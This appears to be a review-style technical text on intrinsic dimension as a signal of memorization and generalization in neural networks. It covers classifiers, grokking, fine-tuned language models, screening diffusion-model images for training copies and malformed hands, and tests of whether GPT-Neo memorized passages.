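Differences in architecture don't complicate comparisons within a single training run, because the network and its data stay the same. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels and used the fitting of those labels as the test for memorization. They report that the local dimension of the representations first falls as the network learns the patterns that most labels follow, then rises steadily as it fits the wrong labels.

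Their explanation is that fitting a wrong label distorts the arrangement of points around the image. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" starts out among other cats, and the network must move its representation away from them to fit the label. The neighbourhood then varies in more directions, which raises the local estimate of intrinsic dimension. They expect the same rise even around correctly labelled images if training goes on long enough to overfit.

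They used the rise as a signal to change the training. Once the dimension starts to increase, their method trains the network towards a mixture of each given label and the network's own prediction, instead of the label alone. The label gets less weight as the dimension rises. This improved test accuracy when many labels were wrong.

However, the same curve can appear without substantial overfitting. Ansuini and colleagues saw the dimension of the last hidden layer fall and then slowly rise in a VGG-16 network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the later rise as a tendency of poorly regularized networks, meaning those with little to discourage overfitting. A rising estimate is therefore a reason to check a model for memorization, but not proof of it.

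Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, studied where in a network memorization arises. They also permuted some of the training labels, but measured the dimension and radius of each class's cloud of points, using an earlier version of the theory behind Chou and colleagues' effective dimension. Memorization occurred mainly in the deeper layers, where the dimension and radius decreased, while the early layers hardly changed.

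Ma, Wang and colleagues associate memorization with a higher dimension, measured among an image's nearest neighbours, whatever their labels. Stephenson and colleagues associate it with a lower one, but they group images by label. To memorize a set of unrelated images that all have the label "truck", a network has to bring their representations together, which makes the group more compact. Moving those representations can still make the local neighbourhoods more complicated. A reported rise in dimension during memorization is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which points the researchers grouped together.

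Stephenson and colleagues also tested their conclusion by resetting the weights of only the last few layers to their values from earlier in training, before much memorization had occurred. This restored the network's ability to generalize. The experiment is good evidence about where the memorization was, but resetting the weights changes many things about the network besides dimension.

### Grokking

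Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes fit all their training examples early, perform badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn to solve them. Researchers call this late jump grokking. It is a useful test because the networks memorize long before they generalize.

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime, varying the weight decay and the share of examples used for training. When a model grokked, meaning that its accuracy on new examples jumped, the TwoNN estimate of its last layer's intrinsic dimension dropped at the same time. The lowest dimension reached during training averaged 8.53 for the models that grokked and 16.16 for those that did not within 40,000 steps. In some runs that grokked late, the estimate rose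 sharply before it fell, so anyone watching only for a fall would have misread the start of the change.

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with addition modulo 197, in which 155 plus 88 gives 46. They used a local version of TwoNN. They took the vectors of individual tokens from the last layer, found the 64 other vectors nearest to each one, ran TwoNN within that neighbourhood, and averaged the results over the sampled tokens. All the tokens came from training examples.

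In every run, the average rose during the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the runs that learned to generalize, but stayed mostly flat in the runs trained on only 10% or 15% of all possible sums, which did not grok within 60,000 steps. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in all runs, so it could not have distinguished the two groups.

Ruppik and colleagues found that the dimension dropped as validation accuracy began to rise. They say that the dimension predicts grokking, but it gave no advance warning. It is still useful because it detected the change without held-out examples. The values also need careful interpretation, because an exact solution to modular addition can be so symmetrical that TwoNN has no stable value, as Kam and colleagues showed.

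### Fine-tuning language models

Ruppik and colleagues also studied language models during fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular kind of data. Here they used 60,000 token vectors from the last layer, with neighbourhoods of 128 vectors.

In one experiment, they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize emotions in dialogue. The average dimension fell from about 9.9 to 7.3 in the first pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 by the end of training. Validation loss rose strongly over the same period, the usual sign of overfitting. Average accuracy weighted towards common emotions declined after the second pass, while the average that counts all emotions equally improved at first and then levelled off. The model may have been memorizing rare cases, but it also became better at recognizing some of them.

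The rise of about 0.75 is fairly small. In a separate check on a related model, RoBERTa, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate changed the estimate by more than one. Such a change can be trusted only if the numerical precision, sampling and neighbourhood size stay constant throughout training.

Another experiment supports the method better. Ruppik and colleagues trained a model to keep track of what a user wants during a conversation. Its validation loss was lowest after about 7,500 batches, which suggested stopping there, but its accuracy kept improving until about 25,000 batches. The dimension fell throughout that period and levelled off at about the same point as accuracy. Validation accuracy could also have been used to decide when to stop, but measuring it requires labelled examples, whereas estimating the dimension does not.

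Fine-tuning mostly affected the dimension of the kind of text used for it. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a set of dialogues, the average dimension for similar dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while for Wikipedia and Reddit text it changed by at most 0.10. The fall was about the same for dialogues in the training set and held-out ones, so the estimate responded to a familiar kind of text rather than to the storage of particular passages. However, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia lowered the dimension for Wikipedia but also raised it for Reddit and the dialogues.

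These averages are useful mainly for comparing a model with its own earlier versions. Ruppik and colleagues warn against comparing the values between architectures, which rules out a fixed threshold such as "below eight is safe".

### Dimension in weight space

Some studies of "intrinsic dimension" and generalization concern a network's weights. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li, Farkhoor and colleagues asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs to solve a task. They fixed the random starting weights *θ*₀ and a random matrix *M*, and trained only a short list of *d* numbers, *z*:

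*θ* = *θ*₀ + *M* *z*

They then increased *d* until the network reached 90% of its normal performance. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 numbers for MNIST with correct labels. Fitting random labels took about 190,000 numbers, in a larger network with 959,610 weights. Memorization has a high dimension in this sense because random labels have no pattern that a few numbers could capture. The dimension also depends on the architecture. A convolutional network needed only about 290 numbers for the correctly labelled digits. Measuring the dimension this way takes many separate training runs, so it cannot serve as a check on a model in use.

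*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the dimension of the path that the weights follow during training. It treats the weights at successive steps as a cloud of points and estimates the cloud's dimension with persistent homology. The paper derives a bound on the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance, in terms of this dimension. In the experiments, networks with higher-dimensional paths tended to have a larger gap.

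In *On the limitations of fractal dimension as a measure of generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found that training settings confound this correlation. The learning rate, for example, affects both the path of the weights and the generalization gap, so the two can correlate without a direct link. Fractal dimension also failed to predict how well networks generalize when they start from deliberately poor initial weights.

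Their results are not directly about activations, but the same objection applies to studies of activations. The learning rate and weight decay also affect the dimension of a network's representations, and none of the comparisons of representations above removes their effect in this way.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

The four main comparisons of trained networks control for different things:

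| Study | What differs between the networks | What is about equal | What lower dimension goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Architecture, depth and size | Training images | Lower error on the same classes |
| Yu and colleagues | Architecture, size and pretraining data | Images used for the estimate | Higher accuracy on ImageNet |
| Brown, Juravsky and colleagues | Weight decay or dropout | Architecture and training accuracy | Higher accuracy on the same classes, up to a point |
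| Chou and colleagues (CIFAR-10 networks) | Learning rate and weight decay | Architecture and training accuracy; test accuracy varies by a few points | Lower accuracy on new classes |

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues provide the most informative comparison for accuracy on the same classes. Besides studying grokking, they trained many copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. All the copies fitted their training data perfectly. Stronger regularization lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer, and at moderate strengths it also improved accuracy on new images.

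As regularization increased beyond the best setting, the last layer's dimension kept falling but accuracy fell too, so the lowest dimension did not identify the best network. The peak dimension, meaning the highest in any layer, always occurred early in the network and also dropped soon after the best setting. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues suggest that the early layers of an overly regularized network no longer extract enough varied features. The ratio of the peak dimension to the last layer's dimension was a better guide, since higher ratios went with higher accuracy.

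They attribute the early peak to errors in the estimator. Schulte and Rügamer object that the estimates do not track the true dimension. If they are right, the estimates can still be good predictors, but the explanation in terms of simpler or richer features becomes less certain.

The link between dimension and generalization thus holds when architecture is fixed and training accuracy is equal, but its direction depends on the amount of regularization and on whether the new images belong to familiar classes. The studies with a fixed architecture don't show whether the link also holds when training settings are fixed, because they vary those settings to produce the differences in dimension.

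### Changing the dimension itself

A direct test would change only the dimension of the representations and see whether generalization changes. None of the classifier experiments does this. Weight decay and dropout alter much more than the dimension. Ma, Wang and colleagues use the dimension to decide how to change the labels, and Stephenson and colleagues restore earlier weights. Chou and colleagues leave interventions, such as a training penalty based on geometry, to future work. *Autoencoders with Intrinsic Dimension Constraints for Learning Low Dimensional Image Representations* (2023) comes closer by constraining intrinsic dimension during training, but autoencoders learn to reconstruct images rather than classify them.

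Such a test would also need a careful definition of "everything else". Suppose we multiply one coordinate of a classifier's last hidden layer by a million and divide the matching output weights by a million. The predictions do not change, so the network generalizes as well as before. But the stretched coordinate now dominates the distances between points, and if it varies across all the inputs, a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension falls to about one. A low estimate therefore cannot improve generalization by itself. At most, it can be a sign of something useful that ordinary training tends to produce, and penalizing the estimate during training could lower it without any other benefit.

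## Screening generated images for copies and for malformed structure

A company that runs an image generator may want to hold back copies of training images and pictures with a broken structure, such as a hand with six fingers. To do this, it has to judge each picture individually. Researchers have measured the local dimension of the generator's own manifold at each picture, and have linked copies to a dimension that is too low and malformed hands to one that is too high.

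### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross and colleagues' manifold memorization hypothesis is that a generator has memorized an image if the generator's manifold passes through the image but has too few dimensions there. Let *m* be the dimension of the model's manifold at the image and *d* the dimension of the real data's manifold there. If the model copies because it has overfitted, *m* is below *d*. If it copies because the real data vary in few ways near the image, *m* equals *d* and both are low. The hypothesis assumes a good model, whose manifold roughly coincides with that of the real data. In a badly fitted model, the dimension has no clear connection with copying.

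Overfitting in this sense makes near-copies practically certain. In a small ball of radius *r* around the image, the share of the model's outputs is proportional to *r*^*m* and the share of real data is proportional to *r*^*d*. The ratio of the first share to the second therefore grows as *r*^−(*d* − *m*) as the ball shrinks. If *d* − *m* is 5, halving the radius multiplies the ratio by 32. Ross and colleagues use this argument to prove that overfitted images meet an earlier formal definition of copying, which compares the two shares. Copies that come from narrow data don't meet that definition, because the two shares are equal for a perfect model. Comparing the model's likelihoods for training and test images can't detect these copies either.

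Ross and colleagues produced both kinds of copying in one small experiment. They drew 100 training points from a circle and its centre, and by chance one point on the circle had no close neighbours. The trained diffusion model generated near-exact copies of this isolated point, where FLIPD estimated a dimension of about 0 instead of the circle's true dimension of 1. The model also reproduced the centre, where a dimension of 0 was correct.

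Duplicates lower the dimension of the data themselves. If the same image appears twice in independent draws, the data distribution must give that image a positive probability, so the dimension at that image is zero, as it is for a language model's representations. Even a rare image will repeat in a large enough collection. An image with a probability of one in a million has a 96% chance of appearing at least twice in five million draws.

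A perfectly trained model would also have dimension zero at a duplicated image. Ross and colleagues therefore attribute such copies to the data and propose removing the duplicates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, treat duplication as a sampling bias rather than a property of real images. The two groups disagree about what counts as "the real data", since a web crawl contains many repeats that are absent from the range of possible pictures.

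A text prompt lowers the dimension too, because the images that fit a prompt are a subset of all the images the model can produce, and a subset can't have more dimensions than the whole. The title of a famous print, for example, allows much less variation than "a boat at sea." A specific prompt can also cause overfitting if few training images have a matching caption. Every image from a text-to-image model therefore has two intrinsic dimensions, one given its caption and one without it.

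### Tests on two generators and on Stable Diffusion

Ross and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on two models trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model iDDPM and the generative adversarial network (GAN) StyleGAN2-ADA. A GAN turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. They generated 50,000 images from each model and used two similarity measures to look for the training image closest to each generated one. They labelled a small set of close matches by hand as exact copies, partial copies or new images, and assumed that the rest were new.

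They estimated the diffusion model's dimension with the normal bundle method, and the GAN's by counting the independent directions in which the image changes when the random vector changes slightly. In both models the dimension was generally lower at copies than at new images. They also estimated the dimension of the real data, using local PCA on the training set. It was low at the training images behind the exact copies, so the low dimension of the data seems to explain those copies. At the training images behind the GAN's partial copies, the data's dimension was about normal but the GAN's was low, which is consistent with overfitting.

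However, the scores of copies and new images overlapped. The diffusion model result may also be somewhat optimistic, because Ross and colleagues chose the noise level by checking how well the estimate tracked memorization on 1,000 generated images.

The larger test measured the dimension of Stable Diffusion v1.5 at real training images instead of generated ones, so it tested which training images the model had stored. Ryan Webster had already identified 86 images that the model reproduces almost exactly. The comparison set contained 4,251 other images: 2,000 from a collection of attractive web images, 2,000 everyday photographs, and 251 drawings of creatures from the video game Tuxemon.

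Ross and colleagues compared FLIPD estimates with the caption, FLIPD estimates without it, and the length of the guidance vector, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues had proposed as a sign of memorization. A text-to-image model computes one score for the noisy image with the caption and one without it. The guidance vector is the difference between these two scores, and the model adds a multiple of it at each step to follow the prompt more closely.

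All three scores tended to separate the memorized images from the others, and the guidance vector seemed to do so best. The dimension without a caption gave a weaker signal but, unlike the guidance vector, works when an image's caption is missing. The evidence consists of histograms, which don't provide a false positive rate at a chosen threshold. The 86 images are also the clearest cases of copying. Ross and colleagues knew of no way to estimate the real data's dimension at this scale, so they couldn't distinguish overfitting from narrow data.

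### Plain images as false alarms

Visual complexity is the main confounder when low dimension is used to detect copies. A white aeroplane against a clear sky has few features that could vary, so its dimension is low whether or not the model copied it. The GAN images with the lowest estimates were the simplest, and they were not necessarily copies.

Ross and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each estimate by the image's compressed PNG file size. The lowest values then belonged to copies that were not especially simple, such as some of the cars, and the separation improved slightly. But division works only for positive estimates, and FLIPD often gives negative ones with UNets. If two images have estimates of −2,000, dividing by file size gives the more detailed image the higher score, although the correction is meant to lower it. Comparing images of similar file size avoids the problem.

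Image complexity doesn't seem to explain the result in the Stable Diffusion test. The Tuxemon drawings compress to smaller files than the memorized images, yet their estimated dimension was consistently higher.

Osada controlled for complexity more strictly, using the Hessian filter and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. A similarity search through 200,000 generated images, followed by manual inspection, found 126 copies. Osada compared them only with new images whose PNG size was within 249 bytes of the copies' average. The copies had lower dimensions, which separated them from the new images with an AUROC of 99.87%. This is strong evidence that low dimension reflects more than small file size.

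The result is weaker evidence that the detector would work in practice. An AUROC of 99.87% means that, on average, 0.13% of the new images score as more suspicious than a given copy. If that rate held for all 200,000 images, about 260 new images would rank ahead of a typical copy, which is twice the number of copies. The real number would probably be higher, because a deployed detector would also have to score the very plain images that the matching left out.

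The test covers one small model without text prompts, and PNG size is only one measure of complexity. Osada did not run other dimension estimators on the same matched images, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed to the success. Several generated images can copy the same training image, so the 126 copies may represent far fewer independent cases.

### Measuring what the prompt removes

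Kim and Lee deal with plain regions by comparing two models on the same image. They measure the curvature of the log-density along each coordinate, which is high where a pixel can hardly vary. A copied logo has high curvature, but so does a black background that the prompt asked for. They therefore subtract the curvature of a baseline that has overfitted less, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version of the model with the prompt.

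A flat example makes the effect of the subtraction clear. Suppose that near the image the model manifold has *u* dimensions without the prompt and *c* dimensions with it, in a space of *D* coordinates. At noise level *σ*, the curvature summed over all coordinates is (*D* − *c*)/*σ*² with the prompt and (*D* − *u*)/*σ*² without it. The difference is

(*u* − *c*)/*σ*²

so it depends only on the number of dimensions that the prompt removes. The large number *D* cancels, and errors that both scores share in the thousands of perpendicular directions cancel with it.

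The guidance vector measures the same thing. The scores with and without the prompt are equal in every direction perpendicular to the larger manifold and differ only in the *u* − *c* directions that the prompt removes. Each of those directions adds 1/*σ*² to the guidance vector's expected squared length, for the same total of (*u* − *c*)/*σ*². This plausibly explains why the guidance vector did better than FLIPD in Ross and colleagues' test. Kim and Lee prove a more general version of the relation that holds on average over prompts.

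They tested these scores on 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce copies and 219 that do so for v2.1, together with ordinary prompts. Each score is an average over the whole image and over four images per prompt:

| Score | AUROC, v1.4 | Copies caught at a 1% false positive rate, v1.4 | AUROC, v2.1 | Copies caught at a 1% false positive rate, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature with the prompt | 0.861 | 8% | 0.775 | 0% |
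| Difference from the model without the prompt | 0.997 | 98% | 0.995 | 95% |
| Difference from an earlier version of the model | 0.989 | 90% | 0.996 | 96% |
| Squared guidance vector | 0.997 | 98% | 0.997 | 97% |

In the flat example, the raw curvature in the first row ranks images in reverse order of their dimension given the prompt. Its AUROC is 0.861, but at a strict threshold it misses nearly all the copies. Kim and Lee's result supports comparing the model's dimension with a reference value and counts against using one absolute dimension for all images. The figures for v2.1 warrant some caution because about 85% of its memorized prompts begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce similar pictures of flooring.

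Their method also locates the copied region, which a single dimension for the whole image can't do. For example, two images of 64 by 64 pixels could both have a dimension of 64, even though only the second is a copy. In the first, the 64 degrees of freedom change the shape, pose and lighting of the whole scene. In the second, they change only one patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and every other pixel matches a training image.

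For partial copies from v1.4, Kim and Lee compared the regions they marked with known masks of the copied areas. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. The average was 0.90 with the no-prompt baseline and 0.92 with the earlier model, against 0.59 for raw curvature and 0.56 for marking the entire image. They chose the best threshold on these same images, so overlap on new images will probably be somewhat lower. The method is designed to ignore copies that result from naturally simple data, and it isn't suited to a copied style or a celebrity's face, where the possible variation is spread across the whole image.

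### Scarce data and isolated images

A low dimension is a symptom of copying, but it doesn't explain why a model copies one training image and not another. A lack of data is part of the reason. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, cite *Losing dimensions* for the finding that memorization can develop gradually, with the model manifold losing some directions of variation before the model starts to make exact copies. This supports Ross and colleagues' view of partial copies as images that can still vary in some directions.

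Merger and Goldt's theory concerns where in the dataset copying occurs. A diffusion model that perfectly fits a finite training set learns a distribution with a small Gaussian bump around each training image. Where many bumps overlap, the model can generate images between those training images, but an isolated bump yields only copies of its own image.

If there are *P* training images and a share *p* of the data distribution lies within one bump's width of some point, the expected number of training images in that neighbourhood is *Pp*. Merger and Goldt let *P* and *p* change exponentially with the number of coordinates *N*, so that *P* = *e*^(*αN*) and *p* = *e*^(*νN*). The product is *e*^((*α* + *ν*)*N*), which goes to zero as *N* grows if *ν* is below −*α* and to infinity if it is above. In this limit, the model copies in the first case and generalizes in the second, so the same model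 can copy near some points and generalize near others.

One study trained diffusion models on 1,000 or more CIFAR-10 images and measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance from its ten nearest neighbours. It counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than about a third as far away as the second nearest. Isolated training images attracted more copies, and the effect weakened as the training set grew. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sharp one.

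Merger and Goldt's comparison of image classes conflicts with the idea, which Ross and colleagues take from earlier work, that models copy simple images more often. Models copied fewer images of aeroplanes and ships, many of which have plain blue backgrounds, than of cars and trucks. A model trained on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures copied the digits less. Their explanation is that simple images resemble each other and so have many close neighbours.

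Part of the conflict comes from the test for copying, which uses a ratio of distances. If the training set contains an image twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both versions, so the test misses it. Ross and colleagues count such duplicates among the main cases of narrow data. For unique images, local coverage seems a better guide than simplicity to which ones a model will overfit, and it can replace simplicity as the explanation. This is consistent with the dimension account, because an isolated bump that shrinks to a point has dimension zero.

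### Watching an image form

Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, ask at which generation step a copy becomes unavoidable. They define a memorization basin as a set of half-finished images from which every continuation ends in a copy, even with a disturbance of up to a fixed size at each remaining step.

When a diffusion model trained on 4,096 photographs of celebrities generated images, one singular value of the derivative matrix of its noise prediction first rose far above the rest, and then the others caught up. This happened in every run, but both changes were stronger in runs that ended in a copy of a training photograph. After the rise, small disturbances had much less effect on those runs, and the model's prediction of the finished image quickly settled.

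Jaziri and colleagues base their detector on the end of this process, when little noise is left. It approximates the effective rank of the derivative matrix, which for singular values *s*ᵢ is

(Σ *s*ᵢ)² / Σ *s*ᵢ²

On a flat manifold of dimension *d*, the matrix has *D* − *d* equal singular values and *d* zeros, so the effective rank is *D* − *d*. A high effective rank near the end of generation therefore indicates a low dimension. The result supports the dimension account, but the timing of the measurement matters. Halfway through generation, a single singular value dominates and the effective rank is low even in runs that end in copies, so the same formula would suggest a high dimension. The rise of this singular value could be useful for intervening before the copy is complete, and Jaziri and colleagues use the dominant direction to steer generation away from the copy.

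### Malformed images and high dimension

Sobieski and colleagues studied the opposite error, malformed structure. They generated 128 pictures of hands with a diffusion model trained on hand photographs, and one annotator marked each picture as correct or malformed. They estimated the dimension of the model manifold at each picture using the denoising loss, averaged over 32 noise samples.

Malformed hands had higher dimensions than correct ones. The dimension estimate separated the two groups better than measures based on how much the predicted image changes during generation or how much the finished image changes with the starting noise. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that the model manifold has directions at a malformed hand that real hands don't have, such as a freely varying number of fingers.

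The signal depended strongly on the noise level and was much weaker on other kinds of image. The table gives the noise level as a fraction of the whole diffusion process, and its last column shows the effect of a correction described below:

| Images | AUROC of the dimension estimate | Best noise level | Malformed share without and with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.57 | 0.0125 | 6.9%, 5.9% |
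| Human faces | 0.60 | 0.00625 | 8.2%, 4.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.66 | 0.001 | 37.3%, 10.2% |
| Simple shapes | 0.61 | 0.37 | 25.8%, 9.4% |

For the hands, the best level was 0.05. The best levels differ by a factor of up to 370 between subjects, so a level that works for one may not work for another. Sobieski and colleagues chose the levels that performed best, which biases the AUROCs upward.

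An AUROC of 0.60 is too low for useful screening. If the scores of correct and malformed faces follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches only about 10% of the malformed faces. Among 10,000 faces, of which 820 are malformed, this threshold would flag about 80 malformed faces and 460 correct ones.

### Lowering the dimension during sampling

Sobieski and colleagues had more success changing how the model generates images. At each step in a short interval near the end of generation, their method, Intrinsic Quenching, computes how the estimated dimension would change with the image and nudges the image in the direction that lowers the estimate. It does not adjust an image whose estimate is already below a set percentile for that model.

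The share of malformed hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, and annotators chose the corrected hands as among the best 68% of the time, against 40% for the originals. The improvement for animal faces was within the margin of error. The annotators, two machine learning researchers, didn't see the methods' names. However, each method kept the same position on the screen throughout, so they could have learned which position usually had the better hands.

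The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. With one prompt for hands, the malformed share fell from 77% to 53% over 64 images. No single setting worked for every image, although Sobieski and colleagues could easily tune the method case by case. They point out that a correct hand in front of a patterned background could have the same estimate as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain wall. Image complexity therefore confounds high estimates as well as low ones.

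The correction also worked in a test where extra dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The data were 25 clusters of points in a plane, and a sample counted as malformed if it lay far from every cluster. The real data already fill both dimensions of the plane, but the correction still cut the malformed share from 20.2% to 8.9%. Sobieski and colleagues show that the method also moves samples towards peaks of the model's density, which may account for much of its effect. This would also explain why the correction cut malformed digits by almost three quarters when the dimension estimate could only weakly identify them.

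A method that seeks sharp peaks and lowers dimension could reproduce memorized images, because in a model that has memorized images, those images are sharp peaks with a very low dimension. Sobieski and colleagues report that the diversity of correct hands hardly changed, but a few copies among 2,048 images would barely affect an average. Searching the training set for similar images would be a more direct check.

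Ross and colleagues adjusted the internal representation of memorized prompts to increase the FLIPD estimate of intrinsic dimension. The images became less like the training images but often filled with chaotic texture. They got better results by having GPT-4 rephrase the words in a prompt that contributed most to the low estimate. This reduced copying and kept the image closer to the prompt than rephrasing random words did. Choosing the words with the guidance vector worked about as well.

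### A two-sided screening procedure

These results suggest a screen that treats unusually low and unusually high dimensions as reasons for different follow-up checks:

1. Fix the model, the estimator, the noise level and the use of captions, and choose the noise level on labelled images that play no part in the final test. Copies and malformed images may need different levels.

2. Generate a large calibration set with typical prompts. Group the images by subject and PNG size, and record the usual range of dimensions in each group. A plain sky is then compared with other plain skies.

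3. For copies, use the guidance vector or the curvature difference if the prompt is available, and a low dimension for its group if it is not. Compare each flagged image with the training set, and use the curvature map to find partial copies.

4. For malformed structure, use a high dimension only for subjects on which it has worked in a labelled test, such as hands. Send flagged images to a person or to a detector trained for that subject.

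5. After any correction that changes the dimension, run both checks again. Repeat the calibration whenever the model changes.

The follow-up search is essential because copies can be rare. Suppose about 63 of every 100,000 generated images are copies, the rate in Osada's sample, and the screen catches 98% of them at a 1% false positive rate, as Kim and Lee's best scores did. It would flag about 62 copies and 1,000 new images. Blocking every flagged image would mostly block new work, but searching the training set for about 1,060 images takes much less computation than searching it for all 100,000.

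None of these studies tests both thresholds on the same generator. A partial copy with a varied background can have a normal dimension, and so can a plain picture with a malformed hand. A copied picture that is naturally simple may look normal for its group. A company that wants to block famous prints or logos would therefore still need to compare each output with a list of protected images.

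## Testing whether a language model has memorized a passage

Low intrinsic dimension helps researchers find images that a generator has copied because they measure it in the generator itself. The main study of intrinsic dimension and memorized text measures it in a different model from the one that memorized the text. The study shows which kinds of text language models tend to memorize, but not whether a given model has memorized a given passage.

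### The extraction test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise version of the prefix-and-suffix test for memorized text. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extractable if the continuation exactly matches the suffix, which is 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

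They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection. Larger models completed more passages, and all models did better on passages that occur many times in the Pile. Longer prefixes also helped. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of prefix and 65% after 450. These rates are high because the sample deliberately favours repeated text. Since a model that fails the test may complete the passage when given a longer prefix, failure is weak evidence that the model has not stored it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also reports that the result depends more on the text before the prefix when the prefix is short.

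Greedy decoding misses some memorized text too. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens in the suffix but gives the other token a 45% probability and a synonym 55%. Greedy decoding always picks the synonym, so the passage fails the test, although a user who samples from the model would get the exact text almost half the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore measures memorization by the probability of the whole suffix, rather than by a yes-or-no test.

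A model may also pass the test without having memorized the passage. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens or common phrases.

### A passage as a cloud of points

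The intrinsic dimension of a single passage can be estimated by treating each token as one point. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* to tell human writing from machine writing. They ran texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a model that reads text but does not generate it, and kept one vector per token. They then used persistent homology to estimate the dimension of each text's set of vectors. With so few points, estimates from an existing version of the algorithm varied by up to 35% between random seeds, so they averaged repeated runs.

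Wikipedia passages had an average dimension of 9.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The dimension was lowest for texts that repeat one token and highest for strings of random tokens.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) found that dimension rises with the variety of a text's vocabulary and falls when its sentences repeat one another's words. Scientific and technical writing averaged 7.5 to 8, while essays, forum posts and fiction averaged 9 to 10.5. Grammar made little difference. Repetition probably lowers dimension because two uses of one word in similar contexts have similar vectors, which puts some points unusually close together.

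The intrinsic dimension of one passage's token vectors is not comparable with that of a dataset containing one last-token vector per text, and shuffling the tokens can change the two in opposite directions. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling a passage's tokens raises the dimension of its token vectors. They contrast this with earlier work in which shuffling lowered the dimension of a dataset of last-token vectors.

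### Arnold's result

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) combined the two methods. The study used four GPT-Neo models with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and sequences of 150 tokens from Carlini and colleagues' sample of the Pile. Arnold sorted the sequences into three bands by the number of exact copies in the Pile: fewer than 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. He computed token vectors for each sequence with BERT and estimated their intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. He then used the extraction test to find which sequences each GPT-Neo model could complete.

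| Exact copies in the Pile | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Low-dimensional passages memorized more often | The same |
| 10 to 100 | The same, but weaker | Slight reversal |
| 100 to 1,000 | Almost no relationship | Almost no relationship |

Arnold concludes that high intrinsic dimension suppresses memorization unless the passage appears often in the training data. To explain the reversal, Arnold suggests that small models may memorize intricate passages because they cannot compress them.

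The reversal may be due to chance. Arnold divided the passages into 25 groups by dimension and plotted the memorization rate of each group, without a significance test. The sample had 1,000 sequences. Even if each band had that many, a group would contain only 40, and if its true rate were 20%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The dimension estimates are also noisy. With 150 independent neighbourhoods, TwoNN would have a standard error of about 8%, or 0.7 for a passage of dimension 9. The true error is probably larger, because the tokens of a text are not independent. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens, and Viswanathan and colleagues wanted at least 500. Of the estimators Pedashenko and colleagues tried, TwoNN agreed least with the others. But random error in the dimension usually flattens a trend, so it is unlikely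 to explain the clear trend among rarely repeated passages.

### Simple text, predictable text and hidden copies

The intrinsic dimension of a passage, computed from BERT's representations, is the same whether GPT-Neo has memorized the passage, forgotten it or never seen it. The dimension therefore cannot show whether GPT-Neo memorized the passage. At most, it reflects a property of the text that makes memorization more or less likely.

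Predictability is one alternative to that reading. Suppose that any competent model can complete 10% of simple passages and 2% of intricate ones without having seen them, and that memorization adds the same share of the remaining passages at every dimension. If that share is 3%, as it might be for rarely repeated text, the extraction test counts 13% of the simple passages and 5% of the intricate ones as memorized. If it is 70%, as it might be for heavily repeated text, the test counts 73% and 71%. An apparent effect of dimension can therefore be strong at low duplication and nearly disappear at high duplication, even if dimension has no influence on memorization. GPT-2's completions suggest that models can complete some passages without having seen them, and Arnold did not subtract a baseline for these. Predictability would not explain the reversal in small models, though.

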